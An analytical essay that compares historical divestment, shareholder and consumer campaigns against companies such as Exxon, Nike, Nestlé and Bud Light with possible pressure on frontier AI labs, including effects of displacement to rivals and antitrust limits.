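The campaign to divest from coal, oil and gas companies started at American colleges around 2011. *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues, 2021) covers 33 countries from 2000 to 2015 and finds that domestic oil and gas companies raised less new money in countries where more investors had promised to divest. That doesn't prove the promises were the cause, because worries about climate policy or falling profits may have led investors both to make the promises and to put less money into these companies.

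The evidence on lending is stronger. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee studied banks that had adopted policies against financing coal. They found that companies that depended on stricter banks borrowed less and were more likely to close coal-fired power stations. The companies couldn't easily replace the loans, partly because the coal industry had long relied on a fairly small number of banks.

The campaign also affected public debate. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) analysed some 42,000 news articles for *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, a study of one of the movement's leaders. They found that as divestment attracted attention, ideas that had seemed radical, such as a carbon tax, became more prominent. By 2018 Shell was warning its investors that divestment campaigns could affect its share price and its access to capital. The warning shows that Shell took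 the risk seriously, but legal departments write such warnings cautiously, so it doesn't show that Shell had lost money.

An AI divestment campaign might similarly make regulation seem more reasonable long before it affected a lab's finances. A university that sold its shares and cited loss of control over AI would send a clearer message than a customer who deletes an app. But no divestment movement of any size appears to have targeted the frontier labs over catastrophic risk, perhaps because until recently most investors had no shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI to sell.

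### Engine No. 1 and ExxonMobil

In May 2021 a small investment fund called Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil. It owned 0.02 percent of the shares, worth about $40 million. The fund argued that Exxon was wasting shareholders' money and had no plan for falling demand for oil, and it nominated four candidates with experience in the energy industry. Exxon had just lost $22 billion in a year, so other investors were ready to listen. The three largest American fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, each voted for at least some of the candidates. Each Exxon share carries one vote, so there was no founder who could outvote the other shareholders.

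The new directors did not turn Exxon away from oil. In January 2022 the company said it aimed to eliminate net emissions from its own operations by 2050, a goal that left out the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel. It also planned to spend more on projects such as capturing carbon dioxide. But in 2024 it completed a takeover of the shale oil producer Pioneer Natural Resources worth about $60 billion, far more than it planned to spend on low-carbon projects. The same year, it sued two investor groups over a climate proposal and continued the case after they withdrew the proposal. In December 2025 it cut its planned low-carbon spending by about a third.

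Engine No. 1 won over other investors by promising better returns. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and oil prices jumped, producing more oil became the most profitable strategy. Directors who were elected on an argument about profit will have trouble defending a policy that loses money. Shareholders might elect an AI safety expert because an escaped agent could expose the company to huge lawsuits, but they would probably give that director less support for delaying a profitable model because of a risk to the whole world.

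### Conditions on new money

Investors have the most power before they hand over their money. In a private funding round, they can ask for a seat on the board, a veto over certain decisions, or the right to pay in instalments as the company meets agreed conditions. The company has to negotiate if it needs the money and can't get it elsewhere.

OpenAI's investors have used such conditions effectively, though to seek higher returns. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure as a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank led a $40 billion round that would shrink to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change that October and removed the limits on how much investors could earn. Investors still got less than OpenAI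 had planned to give them, because pressure from the attorneys general and others had led it to drop a plan to end the non-profit's control.

In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it valued the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety more than the funding itself. Karnofsky left in 2021, the same year the board added Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy. In 2023 she voted to dismiss Sam Altman, but the staff's letter helped bring him back and she lost her seat. The funder's money therefore helped put safety-minded people on the board, but they couldn't prevent their most important decision from being reversed.

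Before Anthropic's listing, its private investors elected one director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that under an earlier charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61 percent of the board. A confidential agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerned safety. The trust and the founders now elect every director, so these investors no longer have a seat of their own.

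Many of the labs' biggest funders would lose business if training slowed. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which design chips, make them or rent out computing power. None of the six is reported to have asked for a safety condition.

OpenAI gives investors a better opportunity because it is having trouble raising money. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had lowered this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because, as EconoTimes reported, investors had shown less interest than it expected. There is no sign that they held back over safety, but a fund offering $2 billion would supply a tenth of a $20 billion round. It could ask OpenAI to give outside evaluators the access that Altman promised, and withhold half the money until the evaluators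 confirmed that they had it. OpenAI would find this harder to refuse if several other funds set the same condition, since it could not then take their money instead.

### Where outside investors still have a way in

Anthropic's public shareholders would probably achieve more by lobbying the trustees than by campaigning for votes. The trust had four members in late October. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs a health charity, and another member, Ben Bernanke, is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. None of the four is mainly an AI safety researcher, so they may want outside advice on which directors understand the subject.

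The public could gain some influence if the founders disagreed. When a majority of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic would then elect only about a third of its board each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which would slow down anyone trying to replace directors as Engine No. 1 did. The trust would still choose most of the directors.

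OpenAI's private investors can set conditions until it goes public, and perhaps afterwards if it still needs money, but they can't replace its directors unless the foundation agrees. At SpaceX, an outside shareholder can do little more than sell. Alphabet's and Meta's founders can block any rival candidate for the board, and both companies earn enough from advertising to pay for most AI research without asking investors for money. A lawsuit filed in Delaware in 2026 challenges a change to Meta's shares designed to preserve Zuckerberg's control, according to Legal 500. If it succeeds, other shareholders may eventually be able to outvote him.

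Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, so a fund could try to win board seats at either company, as Engine No. 1 did at Exxon. Since 2022, American rules have made this easier by letting shareholders choose individual candidates from both the company's and the challenger's nominees on the same ballot. A new Amazon director would have no vote over Anthropic's board, but could press Amazon to put safety conditions in its next computing contract with Anthropic.

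## What did boycotts and corporate campaigns against other industries achieve?

Campaigners have pressed AI companies for only a few years, so nobody knows yet which of the companies' promises will last. Campaigns against producers of shoes, infant formula and eggs have run for decades. These campaigns won some lasting changes, usually slowly and mostly where the demand cost companies little to meet and outsiders could check compliance.

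### How often do boycotts win?

In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), the sociologist Brayden King studied 133 boycotts of listed companies, each reported by at least one of five national American newspapers between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter won a concession, according to *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), the Kellogg School of Management's summary of his work. Some demands were very small. In 2001 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and promised to increase its minority spending budget by 35 percent.

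In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) found that press attention made companies more likely to concede, especially when their reputations had already been falling. In the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says that press coverage predicts success better than the number of participants, and that a typical boycott has little effect on sales. People who publicly denounce a company often keep buying from it, and others never did. For example, the fried chicken chain KFC loses few customers when animal rights activists boycott it.

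But these studies don't show that lost sales are unimportant. King had no direct measure of the revenue lost to each boycott, so he used share prices. He compared the target's share price over two days with the price predicted from its usual relationship to the market, leaving out days with other big news about the company. Shares fell by an average of 0.5 percent when campaigners announced a boycott and 0.7 percent for each later day of national coverage. For a company worth $10 billion, those falls come to $50 million and $70 million. Investors may have been reacting to the bad publicity or expecting sales to fall.

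Some campaigners target the brand from the start. The Earth Island Institute, an American environmental group, led a boycott of StarKist tuna because the fishing boats that supplied it killed dolphins. According to *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), the group's director wanted people to think of StarKist's owner, Heinz, as the world's largest slaughterer of dolphins while the company was trying to look "health-conscious and caring". He did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce sales. In 1990 Heinz stopped buying tuna from boats whose fishing methods killed dolphins.

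A company can also try to repair its image without conceding anything. McDonnell and King counted press releases about charity, the environment and other good works from 221 boycott targets. The average rose from 2.4 in the six months before a boycott to 3.4 in the six months after, and none of the later releases mentioned the boycott. An AI lab that answers a protest by announcing a fund for safety research may be doing the same.

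The success rate of one in four is almost certainly too high for boycotts in general. King's sample leaves out every boycott that the newspapers ignored, and McDonnell and King think it likely that none of the companies targeted in those boycotts responded. If four boycotts went unreported for each one in the sample, and all the unreported ones failed, the success rate would fall to 5 percent. The sample also leaves out some successes, because it misses companies that gave in to a private threat, as Lowe's did over old-growth timber. And it ends before social media made it easy to announce a boycott. King suggested in 2017 that boycotts had become so common that companies might do better to wait for the public to lose interest.

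### Goya, Bud Light and Tesla

Newer studies use sales records to measure what customers did. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which sells beans and other Latin American foods, praised President Trump at the White House. Many people on social media called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded by buying Goya products. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that posts and news coverage about the boycott outnumbered those about the buying campaign, but Goya's sales rose 22 percent overall and 56 percent in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

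The boycott had a small effect in heavily Democratic counties, but that was also temporary, according to INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?* Latino shoppers, Goya's main customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases. Liaukonyte told MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that the boycott worked best on products like beans, which other brands also sell, and less well on Goya's adobo seasoning. Anyone who judged the boycott by counting posts would have been wrong even about whether sales rose or fell, which is another reason to distrust QuitGPT's totals.

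Bud Light lost far more. In April 2023 the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted the beer on Instagram, and conservatives called for a boycott. Sales fell 28 percent over the next three months, and by more in Republican counties, according to *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024). Drinkers had plenty of similar beers to choose from. Of those who boycotted Bud Light, 38 percent moved to Coors and 23 percent to Miller, according to a Business 2 Community report on the same research.

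The losses lasted partly because retailers gave Bud Light less shelf space as sales fell, so people who had never joined the boycott bought less of it too. The researchers' Harvard Business Review article suggests that this is why the decline in Democratic counties grew over time. The brewer's North American revenue fell by $1.4 billion in 2023. By February 2024, Bud Light had won back only 1.2 percentage points of its lost market share, according to a CNN report quoted by Townhall (2024).

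Mittal, a marketing professor at Rice University, argues that Bud Light was a mediocre beer that had been declining for years, and that the Mulvaney post merely triggered the fall. A long decline may explain why so few drinkers came back, but it doesn't explain a drop of more than a quarter within three months.

The boycotters had no single organisation and no agreed demand that the brewer could meet to end the boycott. It put managers on leave, and its chief executive issued an ambiguous apology, according to Brauwelt. That satisfied neither the conservatives nor the people who thought the company should have defended Mulvaney.

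*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the politics of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, reduced the company's American sales by 1 million to 1.26 million cars between October 2022, when he bought Twitter, and April 2025. Without that effect, Tesla would have sold 67 to 83 percent more cars. Most of the lost buyers chose another electric or hybrid car, which raised rivals' sales of these cars by 17 to 22 percent.

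The estimate comes from comparing counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Before October 2022, Tesla's sales were growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. Afterwards that pattern reversed, while sales of other electric cars and hybrids grew in the places where Tesla's weakened. One of the two methods used assumes that Tesla's earlier lead in Democratic counties would have kept growing at the same rate. The other uses rival cars as a comparison and gives a similar estimate.

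CleanTechnica's *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* (2025) points to other possible causes, including ageing models, stronger competition and a shortage of people who wanted a Tesla and didn't already own one. The last is the most serious problem for the estimate. Democratic counties had bought more Teslas, so they would have run out of new buyers first, which could look like a reaction to Musk. Comparing Tesla with other electric cars controls for a general slowdown in demand, but not for one that affected only Tesla. The estimate also has not yet been peer-reviewed. A large loss of sales is still plausible, because NBC polls found that the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28 percent in 2021 to 92 percent in March 2025.

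In April 2025, after Tesla reported a steep fall in profit, Musk said he would spend less time on his work for the Trump administration. His appointment was due to run out soon anyway, so this may not have been a concession. In July he announced a new political party.

| | Goya | Bud Light | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on sales | Up 22%, back to normal within three weeks | Down 28% in three months, with little recovery in a year | An estimated 1 to 1.26 million cars lost in two and a half years |
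| Substitutes | Close for beans, less so for seasoning | Very close | Closer each year, as rivals launched electric cars |
| Do other people see you using it? | Rarely | Yes, in bars and at parties | Yes, whenever you drive |
| Did the anger reach the core customers? | Latino shoppers kept buying | Yes, many conservatives drank it | Yes, Democrats were the likeliest buyers |

Visibility matters because people judge owners by products they can see, such as cars, more than by products like tinned beans. Some Tesla drivers put stickers on their cars to explain that they had bought them before they knew Musk was "crazy". Like Bud Light, ChatGPT has close substitutes, and many of its users disliked the politics that QuitGPT attacked. But people mostly use ChatGPT in private, and far fewer of them have heard of Greg Brockman than of Musk. ChatGPT also needs no shelf space, so losing some subscribers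 doesn't make it harder for others to find.

### The Disney+ and Hulu cancellations

The closest parallel to a chatbot boycott is the boycott of Disney's streaming services in September 2025. Disney's television network, ABC, suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over remarks about the man accused of killing Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Because the chairman of the federal broadcasting regulator had just threatened ABC, many viewers thought Disney was giving in to government censorship and urged one another to cancel Disney+ and Hulu.

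Churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period, rose that month from 4 to 8 percent at Disney+ and from 5 to 10 percent at Hulu, according to estimates by the research company Antenna in TheWrap's *Disney+ and Hulu Cancellation Rates Doubled Amid Jimmy Kimmel Suspension Saga*. People cancelled 3 million Disney+ subscriptions and 4.1 million Hulu ones. The averages for the previous three months were 1.2 million and 1.9 million, so there were about 4 million more cancellations than usual.

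Antenna declined to attribute all of these cancellations to Kimmel, with good reason. Average churn across the large streaming services rose from just under 5 percent to 7 percent in September, according to StreamTV Insider's *Did the Kimmel kerfuffle cause Disney+, Hulu churn to double?*. Several rivals had raised prices, the American football season was starting, and new sports services had just launched. If Disney's cancellations had risen only in line with that average, there would have been about 4.3 million, so a more cautious estimate of the boycott's effect is the remaining 2.8 million. Some of those may also have been due to the price rise Disney announced that month.

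Many cancellations didn't last. A person familiar with Disney's figures told TheWrap that cancellations were lower than Antenna reported, that the surge quickly subsided and that some subscribers had come back. Disney+ also had its best month for new sign-ups since March, perhaps because people returned once Kimmel did.

Disney's own results can't settle the matter. Disney reported a net gain of 12.4 million Disney+ and Hulu subscriptions that quarter. But before the suspension, it had forecast a gain of more than 10 million, mostly from a deal with the cable company Charter, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Streaming and parks shine for Disney in Q4*. New subscriptions from that deal would have hidden a large number of cancellations by angry customers.

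Disney put Kimmel back on the air after six days. The demand was very clear, and Disney could meet it immediately, publicly and without anyone else's help. Unions and hundreds of celebrities had protested while subscribers cancelled, and Disney has never said how much each influenced its decision. But managers could see subscribers leaving and had little to gain by waiting.

If ChatGPT's monthly churn doubled as Disney's did, from roughly 3.6 percent to 7.2, OpenAI would lose an extra 1.8 million of its 50 million paying consumers in a month, nine times as many cancellations as QuitGPT claims. If all of them had paid $20 a month and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would lose $432 million, or about 2 percent of its revenue at the end of 2025. So even a boycott on Disney's scale could, through lost subscriptions alone, win only a concession that cost OpenAI little.

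### Nike and wages in Indonesia

The anti-sweatshop campaign against Nike began by criticising how little its suppliers paid workers. In 1992 the labour activist Jeffrey Ballinger published the pay slip of an Indonesian woman who made Nike shoes for about 14 cents an hour. Campaigners wanted Nike to make its contractors pay a living wage, stop abuse and admit independent inspectors. Over the next six years they gave journalists accounts from factories, picketed shops and organised students at universities whose teams wore Nike's clothes.

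At first Nike replied that it didn't own the factories. In May 1998 its chief executive, Phil Knight, admitted that its products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse". He promised a minimum age of 18 in shoe factories, American standards for indoor air, and a role for outside groups in inspections, but not higher pay. Nike's profit fell by about half that financial year, but the Asian financial crisis explains much of the fall.

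*Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, 2010) used a government survey of Indonesian factories to compare wages before and after anti-sweatshop campaigns began. It compared foreign-owned and exporting plants in the industries that activists had targeted (textiles, shoes and clothes) with similar plants in other industries. Real wages rose roughly 10 to 20 percent more in the targeted plants, with higher estimates for districts where Nike, Reebok and Adidas had suppliers.

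The comparison with other plants matters because the Indonesian government was also raising the minimum wage sharply, partly under American pressure. The campaigns may have made contractors obey that law. Harrison and Scorse found no significant loss of jobs overall, but the targeted plants' profits and investment fell, and smaller ones were more likely to close. Nike itself could afford the higher wages, because factory workers' pay made up only a few percent of a shoe's retail price.

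Nike's record on its other promises is weaker. In 2005 it published the names and addresses of its factories, so outsiders could visit them. But *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), by Richard Locke and colleagues, examined Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers and concluded that inspections alone had achieved little. At most suppliers, conditions had stayed the same or got worse. Nike had kept its promise to inspect, but inspectors couldn't change the short deadlines and low prices that led factories to impose overtime.

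A similar gap could appear at an AI lab if it lets evaluators in and publishes their reports but keeps the release schedule that causes the problems they find.

### Nestlé and infant formula

Nestlé promoted infant formula in poor countries, where many mothers had to mix it with dirty water or diluted it to make it last. In 1977 an American group, the Infant Formula Action Coalition, called a boycott to demand that Nestlé stop advertising to the public, giving out free samples and using saleswomen dressed as nurses. Nestlé didn't sell infant formula in the United States at the time, so American boycotters gave up its coffee and chocolate instead. People who object to DeepMind's military work could likewise avoid Google's other products.

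The boycott helped to produce an international standard. In 1981 member states of the World Health Organization voted 118 to 1, with the United States opposed, to adopt a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes. Nestlé then set up a commission under Edmund Muskie, a former US secretary of state, to investigate complaints about its marketing. In 1984 Nestlé agreed to follow the code and settled four disputed points with the campaigners, including free supplies to hospitals, and they ended the boycott after seven years.

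Four years later, other campaigners restarted the boycott because they found that Nestlé and other companies were still giving hospitals free formula. It has continued since, but much more quietly. Nestlé says it follows strict rules, which it has tightened several times, though its critics point out that those rules are narrower than the code. The Access to Nutrition Initiative, a non-profit that rates food companies, gave Nestlé about 57 percent in its 2021 index of how well formula makers followed the code, the second-best score in the industry.

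Nestlé's marketing changed, and the worst practices of the 1970s, such as the fake nurses, largely disappeared. But campaigners have spent more than four decades checking whether the company is keeping a promise about marketing, which outsiders can see in any clinic or shop. A promise about what an AI lab does inside its data centres would be much harder to check.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have had more success asking food companies to stop buying eggs from hens kept in small wire cages. Groups such as The Humane League and Mercy for Animals first approached a company privately. If it refused, they published undercover footage of egg farms, picketed its restaurants and filled its social media pages with complaints. When one company gave in, they moved on to its closest competitor.

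About 200 American companies made cage-free pledges in 2015 and 2016, most with a deadline of 2025 or 2026. The worldwide total has since passed 2,000. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of these groups, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2023. The coalition has a reason to overstate this figure, because it wants its campaigns to look successful, but also a reason to understate it, because it needs to identify companies that break their pledges.

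That rate probably overstates the campaign's success, because the companies with early deadlines tended to be those that could switch most easily. McDonald's finished converting its American restaurants about two years ahead of schedule. Supermarkets have found switching harder because their customers can choose the cheapest eggs, and in a trial organised by the egg industry, cage-free eggs cost about a third more to produce. Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, replaced its promise to go entirely cage-free by 2025 with a target of about 70 percent by 2030.

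In 2016, about 12 percent of American laying hens lived outside cages. By early 2024, about 40 percent did, an increase of some 80 million hens. State laws caused part of this increase, especially California's, which has banned the sale of eggs from caged hens since 2022. The companies' pledges made such laws easier to pass, since a business that has promised to stop using cages has less reason to oppose a ban. But the US Department of Agriculture had estimated that about three-quarters of the national flock would need to be cage-free for companies to keep all their promises. Most hens in the rest of the world still live in cages.

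### Do frontier labs meet the same conditions?

The successful campaigns all asked for something precise that cost the company little compared with its profits. Customers could easily buy something else, or the company had a brand too valuable to risk. The company could also make the change without waiting for its competitors, and outsiders could check whether it had. Where outsiders could not fully check, as with Nike, campaigns won promises more easily than results.

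The table tests frontier labs against these conditions with two demands, one small and one large:

| Condition | Admit outside evaluators with full access | Halt training of more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and affordable demand | Yes, if campaigners list the documents, staff and models that evaluators may see | No, it could cost billions, and campaigners would have to define "more capable" |
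| Easy substitute | Yes for consumers, less so for businesses | No, because customers have no leading lab to reward for having stopped |
| Valuable brand | Yes at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Yes, but the brand is worth less than the next model |
| Able to comply alone | Yes | Technically yes, but the lab would fall behind its rivals |
| A way to check | Yes, the evaluators can say what they were refused | Not from outside, though evaluators inside the lab could help |

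Demands about military use or politics fall between these two. A lab can drop one contract, and a donor can stop giving, without changing how the lab trains its models. Donations that appear in public filings are easy to check, but classified contracts are nearly impossible to check. Catastrophic risk is the hardest subject for these campaigns, because the demands that would most reduce it fail nearly every test in the table.

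Labs can also absorb bad publicity better than most of the companies in King's sample. He found that share prices fell less at companies with spare money, and Anthropic has more than $100 billion of it. No boycott in his data received more than six newspaper articles after the first reports, while OpenAI gets more than that on an ordinary day, so one more critical story is unlikely to shock its investors. The labs that care most about their reputation may still be vulnerable, since the most admired companies in King's study drew 4.4 times as much boycott coverage as companies too obscure to be ranked for reputation. The Kellogg School of Management quotes his advice that such companies are "better off conceding early". Anthropic would therefore be an easier target than xAI, though it may have fewer concessions left to make.

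The comparison also fails because these campaigns were slow. Nike's critics needed six years to get Knight's speech, Nestlé's needed seven to get an agreement, and McDonald's took more than eight to change its eggs. Frontier labs release new models every few months, and a promise with a ten-year deadline would be almost worthless if the danger arrived in three years.

Partial success is also worth less with AI. If nine food companies in ten keep their pledges, the hens that supply them are better off whatever the tenth does. The care taken by nine AI labs may not protect anyone if a tenth trains a system that escapes human control. Campaigners against catastrophic risk therefore need nearly every leading lab to comply, a level of compliance that none of the older campaigns reached.

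Those campaigns could also show the public a victim. People saw the dolphins, the hens and the pay slip. AI safety campaigners' nearest equivalent is the break-in at Hugging Face, which harmed a company that few people outside the industry had heard of. Campaigners on military use or child safety can point to people who have already been harmed, which may be why they find it easier to recruit ordinary customers.

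The egg campaigns' method would still be worth copying for small demands. They took one fixed request from company to company, and each company that agreed made it harder for the next to claim that the change was impossible. They also maintained a public list of which companies had kept their promises. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, has done something similar for the safety promises AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But a list of broken promises puts pressure on a company only if enough people are ready to act on it.

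## Does pressure on one AI company slow the industry or move the work to a rival?

When a campaign persuades one AI company to give up risky work, a rival may take it over. If the company gives up an amount *A* and rivals take over a fraction *d* of it, the net reduction is

*A*(1 − *d*).

Suppose a lab drops 100 units of risky work. If rivals pick up 20 of them (*d* = 0.2), the industry does 80 units less. If they pick up 90 (*d* = 0.9), it does only 10 units less, although the campaigners won the same concession.

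The effect on safety also depends on how careful the rival is. If each unit carries a risk *r*<sub>1</sub> at the first lab and *r*<sub>2</sub> at the rival, total risk falls by

*A*(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *d* × *r*<sub>2</sub>).

With *A* at 100 and *r*<sub>1</sub> at 1, the fall in risk is:

| | Rival half as risky | Rival equally risky | Rival 1.5 times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.2 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
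| *d* = 0.9 | 55 | 10 | −35 |

A negative number means that the concession made the world more dangerous. At *d* = 0.9, this happens if the rival is more than about 11 percent riskier than the lab that gave way. At *d* = 0.2, the rival would have to be more than five times as risky.

### Who took over Google's work on Project Maven?

After Google's staff forced the company out of Project Maven in 2018, the Pentagon continued the project and soon found other suppliers. Palantir became the most important, while Amazon and Microsoft did some of the work as subcontractors. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven's main software, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. Google's own contract had been worth at least $15 million, though people at the company expected in internal emails that it would reach $250 million a year.

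In the long run, then, *d* was close to 1. The protest may have delayed the programme while the Pentagon looked for replacements, but nobody seems to have measured the delay. The work also moved to a company whose main business is selling to armies and intelligence agencies, where staff are much less likely to revolt. In 2026 the Pentagon replaced a supplier even faster, when OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

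In such cases, the work often moves to a rival because one rich buyer wants it done and several companies can do it. By contrast, if a lab stops training a model, no customer hands the unfinished model to a rival. The rival continues training its own, perhaps with some of the first lab's customers, researchers and chips.

### Where did ChatGPT's customers go?

No published figures show where the people who joined QuitGPT took their money. Anthropic announced at the end of February that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. That figure includes people who had never paid for ChatGPT and people who now pay for both, so it can't be used to calculate *d*.

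A large share of the people who left OpenAI probably moved to another lab, because QuitGPT recommended Claude and Gemini. Most Bud Light boycotters also switched to a close rival. If QuitGPT took 200,000 subscribers from OpenAI, as it claims, and 70 percent of them bought a similar plan elsewhere, competitors would have gained $33.6 million of the $48 million a year that OpenAI lost.

Moving the spending to a rival would not trouble a customer who left over Greg Brockman's donation, since the new supplier hadn't made one. For a customer worried about catastrophic risk, the switch helps only if the new lab is more careful with the money, and it doesn't slow the industry down.

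### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic changed its policy for managing catastrophic risks because it feared that rivals would move ahead if it held back. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. The company argued in it that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

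Anthropic's old safety promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from looser safeguards than before and tightens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. It kept the protections it already had, but turned protection against theft of its models by a foreign state into a recommendation for the whole industry.

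Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because that could trigger a pause. But many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

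The new policy shows that a leading lab believes in displacement, but not that displacement happens. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A company that profits from continuing also has an interest in believing that stopping would be useless.

Nine months later Anthropic did slow down alone, announcing a six-week training delay on 30 November. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller experiments continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

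Staff pressure may have contributed. Days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed some of this in his essay, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), a later Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. The company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day despite the delay, although they had been volatile since the listing and other news may have moved them.

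How much a delay like this slows the industry depends on the lab's lead. Suppose the leading lab is eight weeks ahead and rivals don't change their plans. If it waits six weeks, the world reaches the next level of capability six weeks later. If it waits six months, the delay is only eight weeks, because the second lab gets there first. A lab that isn't in the lead can't delay this by waiting, though it can still make its own model safer.

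### Do campaigns punish the wrong company?

Baron and Diermeier's model predicts that campaigners will press the company most likely to give way. If they do this with AI labs, they may weaken the most careful company and leave the others alone. Anthropic has drawn hunger strikers, while xAI faces little pressure even from its own staff. thezvi found xAI conspicuously absent from the companies whose employees had signed Pacing the Frontier.

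Critics can accuse a company of breaking its promises only if it has made some, so a rival that promises nothing avoids that criticism. A contributor to the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier warning that commitments may be too hard to enforce on every company, leaving only the responsible ones bound by them. Managers at other companies also have a reason to refuse concessions if they see that each one invites another demand.

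Pressure on one AI company could plausibly move work to a less careful rival, but nobody has shown that this has happened. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly through a year of protests, so the protests evidently didn't shift much business to less careful labs. Campaigners can reduce the danger by making the same demand of every lab and publishing the answers side by side.

### Can a concession spread?

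Pressure on one company can also help campaigners across the industry, if rivals copy the concession instead of taking over the work. The best evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks. But governments were asking companies for them by 2024, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Anthropic's first policy is also not known to have been a response to protest.

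Standards can also fall when labs copy each other. Williams and Freund worry that other labs will use Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A lab can also copy a rival's safeguard in a weaker form. For example, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators but then gave outsiders narrower access.

Employees can carry a demand from one company to another. The Irish Times reported that after Jacob Coxon resigned, staff at several labs used encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. These contacts make it easier to raise the same demand at every company at once, which would lower *d*. So far, they have led to statements more readily than to the same concession from several companies. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI jointly opposed two military uses,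 but both companies still signed with the Pentagon.

A company that accepts a costly limit also has a reason to want a law imposing it on everyone else. Amodei now says only a law can make everyone comply. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Hours after his essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

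The labs clearly ask for regulation, but there is almost no evidence that their requests have produced any. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan counted no new laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can afford audits more easily than small ones. Meanwhile, Brockman was helping to fund a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. A lab's support for a law is therefore more credible when its lobbyists and its executives' donations support the same position.

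### Which agreements would break antitrust law?

Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Judges condemn some agreements automatically, including those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow development could count as a limit on output, in which case a good safety reason would probably not make it legal. The law firm says a court would take a very different view of labs that pay for safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

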